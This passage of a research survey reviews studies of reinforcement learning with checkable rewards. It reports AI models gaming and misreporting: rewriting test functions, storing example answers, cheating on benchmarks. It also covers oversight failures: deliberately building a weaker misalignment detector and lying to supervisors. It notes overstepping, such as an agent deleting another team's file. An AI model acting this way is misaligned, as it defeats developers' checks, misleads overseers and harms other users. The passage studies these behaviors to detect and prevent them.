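A bigger problem for interpretation is that the rubric-trained policy benefited from a much stronger model, Gemini, which wrote the rubrics and marked the examples. Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics because that would have taken too much computation, so they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini. The rubric mark improves what the reward measures, but it is a single number for the whole solution, so it does not identify the step that deserves the credit.

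### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model may also write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduce two metrics to study this. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the written text. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave originally. They repeat this for every k and compare each result with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

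CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability before it starts writing and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10% for the first four-fifths of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.42 bits.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning text determines an answer without the question. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model returns the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still point to one answer.

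In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles with rule-based scoring. The model could follow instructions but had no earlier RLVR training. They chose tasks the model could already solve some of the time, and used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

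RLVR improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was needed by training the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The outcome reward therefore preserved useful reasoning on tasks that required it, but did little to shape the reasoning text on tasks the model could solve without reasoning.

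CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

A sample solution from the MATH experiment shows that neither metric measures validity. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model instead described a triangle with the wrong corners, a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, whose area is also 4.5. Yu and colleagues present this solution as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. It is clearer and more detailed, but it is also a false positive, because the model got the correct area from the wrong shape.

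### Two repairs for unused reasoning

The first repair is to fine-tune the model on good reasoning before RLVR. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero and collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained on the reasoning but not on the final answers. The table gives approximate results after the RLVR stage that followed:

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
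| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

The second repair adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward and needs no worked solutions. A weight of 1 gave the best results, and rewarding either metric generally raised the other too. Final accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by restating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also measured SR with such restatements removed, and it still improved.

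These rewards still do not require valid reasoning, because an answer can depend on reasoning that is nonsense. On a task about finding the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with arbitrary-looking numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, also found that accuracy improved without better reasoning. They trained models on activity scheduling and on finding the longest increasing subsequence, using problems with a single best solution. Scores rose, often because training reinforced superficial heuristics.

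### The case that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

Outcome rewards can still improve reasoning if sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound rollout has the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

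sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains on average and unsound reasoning loses, even though the checker never reads either.

In the example above, α is 1 and β is 0.05. When 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, the average advantages are +1.78 for sound rollouts and −0.44 for unsound ones. When only 2% do, they are +3.67 and −0.07. Unsound reasoning then gets almost no penalty on average, and each unsound rollout that happens to reach the correct answer gets the same +3.67 as a sound one.

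The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, so it can miss shortcuts that work unusually well. Suppose that on the harder problem, the model recalls a memorized answer in a few rollouts and is right in 30% of them. The overall success rate is 6.9%, so the shortcut has an average advantage of +0.91, and GRPO reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β when a model's biases happen to produce right answers, but a shortcut like this can gain even when α does exceed β. They also note that the theorem does not guarantee that better reasoning on the training problems will carry over to new ones.

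Their experiments respond to a puzzle about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RLVR models did better with few attempts, but that their base models covered more problems with many. The paper concluded that RLVR makes correct responses more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's extra successes are false positives. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. If D of G sampled attempts qualify, the estimate is

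CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the *DAPO* team had trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. The trained model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The earlier paper had also reported valid reasoning among the base model's solutions, so false positives may not explain all of its extra successes.

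Wen and colleagues also repeated the *DAPO* training run and measured what share of correct answers had sound reasoning. This share rose throughout training on both easy and hard problems. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easy problems correctly almost every time, while a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard problems, the success rate rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

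The two sides mostly measure different things. Wen and colleagues measure whether training produces more sound solutions than the base model did. Mang and colleagues measure how many correct answers are unsound after training, without a comparison to the base model. The same run can support both sides. Suppose training raises sound reasoning from 2% to 10% of attempts, and a recall shortcut raises the success rate of the other attempts from 5% to 30%. Sound solutions become five times as common, but the unsound share of correct answers rises from 71% to 73%. CIR and SR are different again, because an argument can determine the answer completely, or play no part in producing it, whether or not it is sound.

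### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Higher accuracy after RLVR does not show that the model learned from correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with several replacements. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, but rewarding only selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

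Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining effect to GRPO's clipping, which favors behavior that is already common. For this Qwen model, one such behavior was writing solutions as Python code without running it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Spurious rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can explain only part of the gain, because if those success rates had stayed the same, using code every time would have added 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

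Another possible explanation is that models memorized the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that the key factor is model-task alignment, meaning how well the model can already do the task, which they measure by Pass@K before training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic. Neither model could complete the text of the Operation or Puzzle problems from their openings, which suggests that they had not memorized them. Both already did well on Operation when given several attempts, but not on Puzzle. The table gives accuracy in percent:

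| Model and task | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, Puzzle | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The Operation results show that bad rewards can help even when the model has not memorized the test problems, and that the effect is not unique to Qwen. One exception to the rule is SynLogic, another set of logic puzzles, where random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% even though Qwen was weak at these puzzles. Correct rewards still gave the best results in every row.

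*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that the model's existing abilities matter. It reports training two versions of OLMo-2, one with extra mid-training, on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The results still differed, and the choice of rewarded responses could not have been the cause.

A model with prior ability can still give correct answers that its reasoning does not support. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that whether the reasoning supports the answer also affects how much a model learns. When they trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct neared its maximum reward by step 55 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by step 302. By those steps, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and Qwen 29.7. A language model judged that far fewer of Llama's correct answers than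 of Qwen's followed from the reasoning, which suggests that Llama had memorized the answers. Llama also did worse at mathematics once half the training labels were wrong, whereas the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong.

Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics problems before RLVR. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the model's later answers follow from its reasoning more often, and the model improved even with only eight RLVR problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not help in the eight-problem setting. When 70% of the labels were wrong, fine-tuning on full reasoning helped only after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

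## How a hack spreads during training and beyond it

An exploit that starts in one rollout in a thousand can spread to most rollouts within a few hundred updates. Each rollout that uses it earns the reward, which makes later rollouts more likely to use it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the general pattern as "rich-get-richer dynamics". The behavior can also persist after training and appear on tasks the model was not trained on.

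### Why a rare exploit takes over

Suppose honest work passes the checker 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average, while a hack always earns 1. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of a behavior by e^(0.1 × average reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rescaling affects both behaviors equally, so only the difference in reward matters. With every update, the odds of the hack (its probability divided by that of honest work) grow by a factor of

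e^(0.1 × (1 − 0.4)) = e^0.06 ≈ 1.06

A hack used in 0.1% of rollouts starts with odds of 1 to 999. With its log-odds rising by 0.06 per update, it takes ln(999)/0.06, or about 115 updates, to reach even odds.

| Updates | Share of rollouts that hack | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 115 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 150 | 89% | 0.93 |

The reward barely changes for the first 50 updates, then climbs steeply. It would also climb if the model had learned to solve the problems, but attempts without the hack still succeed only 40% of the time.

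The hack's starting share affects the timing less than its reward advantage over honest work does. A hack that starts ten times rarer reaches 50% only 38 updates later. If honest work earned a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the hack would take 230 updates to reach 50%.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population, gives the same result. For small updates, the change in the hack's share p is the step size times the covariance between hacking and reward:

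Δp ≈ 0.1 × Cov(hack, reward) = 0.06 × p(1 − p)

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a small policy trained with GRPO, whose probabilities can all be computed exactly. The reward depended on an action's quality, which was correlated with a separate trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely matching the equation. A habit can therefore spread without being rewarded itself. For example, if rollouts that hack also tend to contain short explanations, short explanations will become more common too.

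When p is 0, the change is also 0, so training never directly reinforces a hack that no rollout contains. This may be why most models trained by reinforcement learning alone in the Countdown-Code experiments never learned to hack. But models often learn to exploit loopholes without any instruction to do so. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes this happening in four training environments with different flaws, such as a proxy measure of success or a reward that the model could tamper with.

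Real training is less smooth than the example. A hack that appears in 0.1% of rollouts has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in a step with 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, so its early growth depends on luck. GRPO also reinforces a hack more strongly when fewer honest attempts succeed. In a group of 16, a single successful hack gets an advantage of +3.87 if every honest attempt fails, but only +0.88 if eight honest attempts succeed.

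The example also keeps honest work at 0.4, though training should improve it and narrow the hack's lead. It leaves out clipping and any penalty for drifting from a reference model, and it treats all problems as one. A real model uses the same weights for many different problems, so a hack rewarded on one can become more likely on others where it has never appeared.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

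Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how soon this happens in practice. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, and left one of two loopholes open.

The prompt for the first loophole mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. A model can write its own version that is easy to pass, and a program that passes it earns the same reward as a correct one. With the second loophole, a program only has to pass the examples printed in the problem, so it can store their answers. The full dataset covers 325 runs under 33 recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the choice and order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate.

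The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset, since a policy that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach the threshold than one that rarely hacked. Earlier work by Li at Prime Intellect had found the initial rate informative, although training dynamics also mattered. The odds example suggests one reason the initial rate can mislead. A hack that starts at 1% but competes with honest work earning 0.8 needs about 230 updates to reach half of all rollouts, twice as many as a hack that starts at 0.1% and competes with honest work earning 0.4.

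With the same starting policy, changing the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate also shifted the onset. Even repeated runs of one training recipe reached the threshold at different times, so Deng, Bie and Ponomareva try to predict a distribution of onsets instead of a single step.

The SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each problem, without modeling the weights of the language model. At every simulated step, it draws a group of rollouts from these probabilities, weights them by their advantages as GRPO would, and shifts the probabilities. A few real runs determine the size of these shifts, including how much a rewarded hack on one problem raises the probability of hacking on the others.

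The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same recipe, tested against five others, was off by 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. One recipe had zero error under both methods. It used less than half the usual learning rate, so probably none of its runs reached the threshold. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%.

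SimHack can also save computing time. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. The simulator therefore starts to save time when a developer wants to compare about three recipes.

Using more rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier. This is plausible, since 16 problems with 64 rollouts each have a 64% chance of producing at least one instance of a hack that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, compared with 23% with 16 rollouts each. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that this happens because the hard problems are left for the end, when there are few genuine solutions to compete with the hacks.

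In real training, four orderings chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings, and raised honest accuracy before the onset by 4.7% in relative terms. So a developer who stops training when hacking appears could train for almost twice as many steps on the same problems.

With the second loophole, many of the programs that passed only the examples were incorrect attempts, and clear cases of stored answers were much rarer. Stored answers still came to dominate training, probably because storing the examples works on every problem, while an incorrect algorithm that happens to fit the examples helps with only one.

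These results come from one model family, one pool of problems, and loopholes that the researchers planted and knew how to detect. A developer who does not know about a loophole cannot label the hacks in the reference runs, so SimHack is of little use against it.

### Gaming on tasks outside training

Training on checkable rewards may also make models more willing to exploit tasks that they never saw in training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings where a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model must answer a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The prompt states that the scoring code will only check that every answer is present and correctly formatted. The model games the test if it makes up an answer without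 mentioning the missing description. In another, a sales agent that is short of its quota can reach it by recording an invalid sale.

In a comparison of four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the later model gamed the tests more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3. The increase was smallest for OLMo, whose earlier version had already been trained on outputs from R1 and QwQ-32B.

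Averaged over the models, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings. The rate increased by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that training also included many coding tasks, so the models might have learned similar tricks there. The models might also have generalized from training in which they did not hack.

The before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of checkable rewards. OLMo's later stage also included training on preferences, and developers had used reward models to train some of the models on a wider range of tasks. Part of the increase also reflects greater competence, because some earlier models made too little progress on the empty-file task to exploit it. This setting counts as a coding task, which makes the 301% harder to interpret. A control model trained for as long on the same problems, but with the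 loopholes closed, would provide a much better test.

The evidence is more direct for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributes the model's tendency to write code for specific test cases at least partly to rewards for doing so in training.

Longer reasoning also increased gaming slightly. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more overall at the higher level, though the error bars overlapped for three. However, every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

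### Learning to please the grader

A model could game new tasks because it has learned particular tricks, or because it has learned to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, since a model that automatically skips difficult tests is hacking even if it never considers the grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behavior.

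They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

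If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. Using two copies rules out the simpler explanation that the documents merely made comprehensions more likely in general, because both copies would then use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

The researchers applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader, even against the stated wishes of users or developers. The gaps stayed small between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, so the model had not simply become more obedient.

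Honesty changed in a similar way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The same happened in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

The measure also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. These results support the measure, but the main trend still comes from one model's training run.

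*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest a reason for the trend. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only when that environment comes up, while reward-seeking, or thinking about what the grader will reward, can be reinforced in any environment. With more varied environments, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

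The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it fits the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where the OLMo pair also changed least. The amount or variety of training may matter more than the use of checkable rewards.

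### From hacking to other misbehavior

Models that learn to hack in training can also misbehave in ways that earn them no reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers a November 2025 study by Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. When the researchers had the model write some of the study's own code, it deliberately built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

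Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite another Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026), as evidence that hacking learned in training may lead to harmful actions after deployment.

Hacking does not always spread this far. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* examines a model trained only by reinforcement learning and finds no sign that it adopted a malicious persona. The model also showed no misaligned behavior or reasoning on some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study. But successful hacks were very rare throughout training, so the model had little hacking to generalize from. The result shows that a model trained in flawed environments can turn out reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence about models that hack in most of their rollouts.

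### How often current models game their tasks

The best current models rarely cheat on at least one recent benchmark, but others still do so often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The AI safety company's page lists four models released in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

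| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating in this benchmark includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

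The wide range of rates shows that capable agents can be trained without frequent cheating. Because the models differ in far more than their rewards, the rates alone don't show what the developers with low rates did differently.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, where a model must break into a system and find a hidden string. Without any instruction against cheating, all but one model cheated. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the evaluation system's files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found much less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of logs.

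### Remedies that keep the final-answer reward

The most direct remedy is to repair the environment so that the hack no longer earns reward, and it works best early. In the odds example, once a repair cuts the hack's reward from 1 to 0, each update multiplies its odds by e^−0.04. A hack that has reached 50% takes about 173 updates to fall back to 0.1%, longer than it took to spread.

In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic attributes an improvement in behavior to updated training environments and gives some evidence for this. The company has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Its audits before release had not revealed how serious the misalignment was, so it added new tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

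Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. They accept that some loopholes will remain, and choose a training recipe that delays when hacking takes over.

Developers can also screen rollouts for hacks before each update. This works better if the trainer gives the hacks it catches a reward of 0 than if it discards them. Suppose the screen catches 90% of the hacks in the odds example. If those rollouts get a reward of 0, the hack earns only 0.1 on average, less than honest work, and dies out. If they are discarded, the remaining 10% still earn the full reward, so the hack keeps spreading, though at first only about a tenth as fast.

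A penalty reverses the growth of hacks only if the share caught is greater than 1 minus the honest success rate. At an honest success rate of 40%, the screen must catch more than 60% of hacks, but at 5% it must catch more than 95%. Screening is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where hacks have the largest advantage. False alarms raise the required share further by taking reward away from honest solutions.

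Instructions are easier to add, and they reduce cheating considerably after training. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, then used a stricter prompt that listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would count as failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation system.

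Four models cheated more in some cases when told not to, but this is weak evidence that instructions backfire. Each combination of model, challenge and prompt was attempted only once, for 1,518 recorded attempts in total, so one or two extra cases out of 23 could easily be chance.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that explicit prohibitions, or permission to give up on an impossible task, substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. A prohibition can cover only the exploits its writer has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in realistic terminal tasks to test whether prompts also prevent exploits they do not mention.

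In the Anthropic study that The Decoder covers, strict prompts against hacking during training made models more likely to sabotage and lie. Anthropic instead tried "inoculation prompts", telling the model while training it that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The idea is that a model hacking with permission does not also learn to break rules. The prompts are meant to stop hacking from spreading into other behavior, but they don't close the loophole.

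## How step-level signals are built

Repairing environments and screening rollouts both leave the final answer as the only source of reward. Step-level signals also score the reasoning steps, either for their validity or for how much they improve the chance of a correct answer.

Developers use step scores in two ways. For selection, the policy generates many complete solutions and a scorer picks one, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. For training, the scores become rewards or advantages that change the weights. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that step-level scorers are often better than outcome scorers at selection, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Good selection results are therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work well in training.

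### Human step labels

The most direct method is to pay people to read solutions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Steps before the mistake were labeled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it were labeled "incorrect". In the wrong crate solution, the division in step 3 would therefore count as incorrect even though the arithmetic is right.

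After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. It used them to train a process reward model (PRM) that predicts after each step whether the reasoning so far is correct. To select a final answer, the team had the PRM score 96 complete solutions per problem and used the scores to weight a vote over their answers. To train the policy, the team generated 96 candidates for each next step, used the PRM to pick the best one, and trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. The team used the PRM here to choose training examples, not to supply rewards for a policy gradient.

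The table compares this PRM with an outcome scorer, a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Every row starts from a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions:

| Method | Wrong final answers | Correct answers containing a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, no scorer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selection with outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Selection with PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
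| Training and selection with outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Training and selection with PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two scorers did about equally well, perhaps partly because the outcome scorer's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the dataset. The last column is imprecise, since the 3.8% becomes 0.5% if both annotators had to see an error and 7.1% if only one did.

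Human-written solutions mattered more than the type of scorer. When the policy started without them and learned from final answers, 12.4% of its correct answers contained a wrong step, even after an outcome scorer selected the answers. That share was 3.7% when the policy started with human-written solutions and then had the same kind of training.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Annotators knew the correct answer but saw no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first bad step. The team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions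 this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

The process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one step's probability drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

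Using this score to select solutions, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, choosing among 100 solutions, the PRM reached 72.9%, an outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Because the PRM and the outcome scorer were trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

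All of these results concern selecting among solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the policy on the PRM's scores, so their work shows that step labels can produce a PRM that selects solutions more accurately, but not whether its scores would work better as a training reward.

People also cannot label rollouts as fast as training generates them. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run alone produced over five million solutions. Human labels therefore have to be collected before the run, and a PRM has to generalize from them to text that no annotator has seen.

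### Labels from repeated continuations

If a program can check the final answer, a model can produce step labels without human annotators. The model takes a partial solution, completes it several times, and counts how many of the final answers match the answer key. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random samples.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the point just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from the point just after it. The estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step's value is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

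*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used continuations to label training data for a PRM. It defines a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, and a soft label, which is the fraction that succeed. Both are computed only from continuations that start after the step, so the step in the example would get a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25. The hard label marks the step as good even though it removed two thirds of the chance of success.

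Math-Shepherd labeled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step and trained the process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels. The labeling required no human work but a lot of computation, about 21 million continuations if the solutions averaged six steps. In a check on 160 steps, hard labels based on four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, apparently because bad steps had more chances to lead to the correct answer by luck.

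When selecting among 256 solutions generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the PRM reached 44.5% on a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome scorer and 39.4% for majority voting. PPO training raised Mistral-7B's score on the full test set from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with an outcome scorer. The outcome rewards also came from a learned model, so the experiment does not compare step rewards with an exact answer checker.

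### Continuations during training

The policy can also generate continuations while it trains. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replace PPO's second network with nine fresh continuations from each step:

V = successful continuations / K

advantage of a step = V after the step − V before it

Here K is the number of continuations. Every token in the step gets the same advantage, −0.5 in the example. The extra continuations are used only to estimate V, not to train the policy directly.

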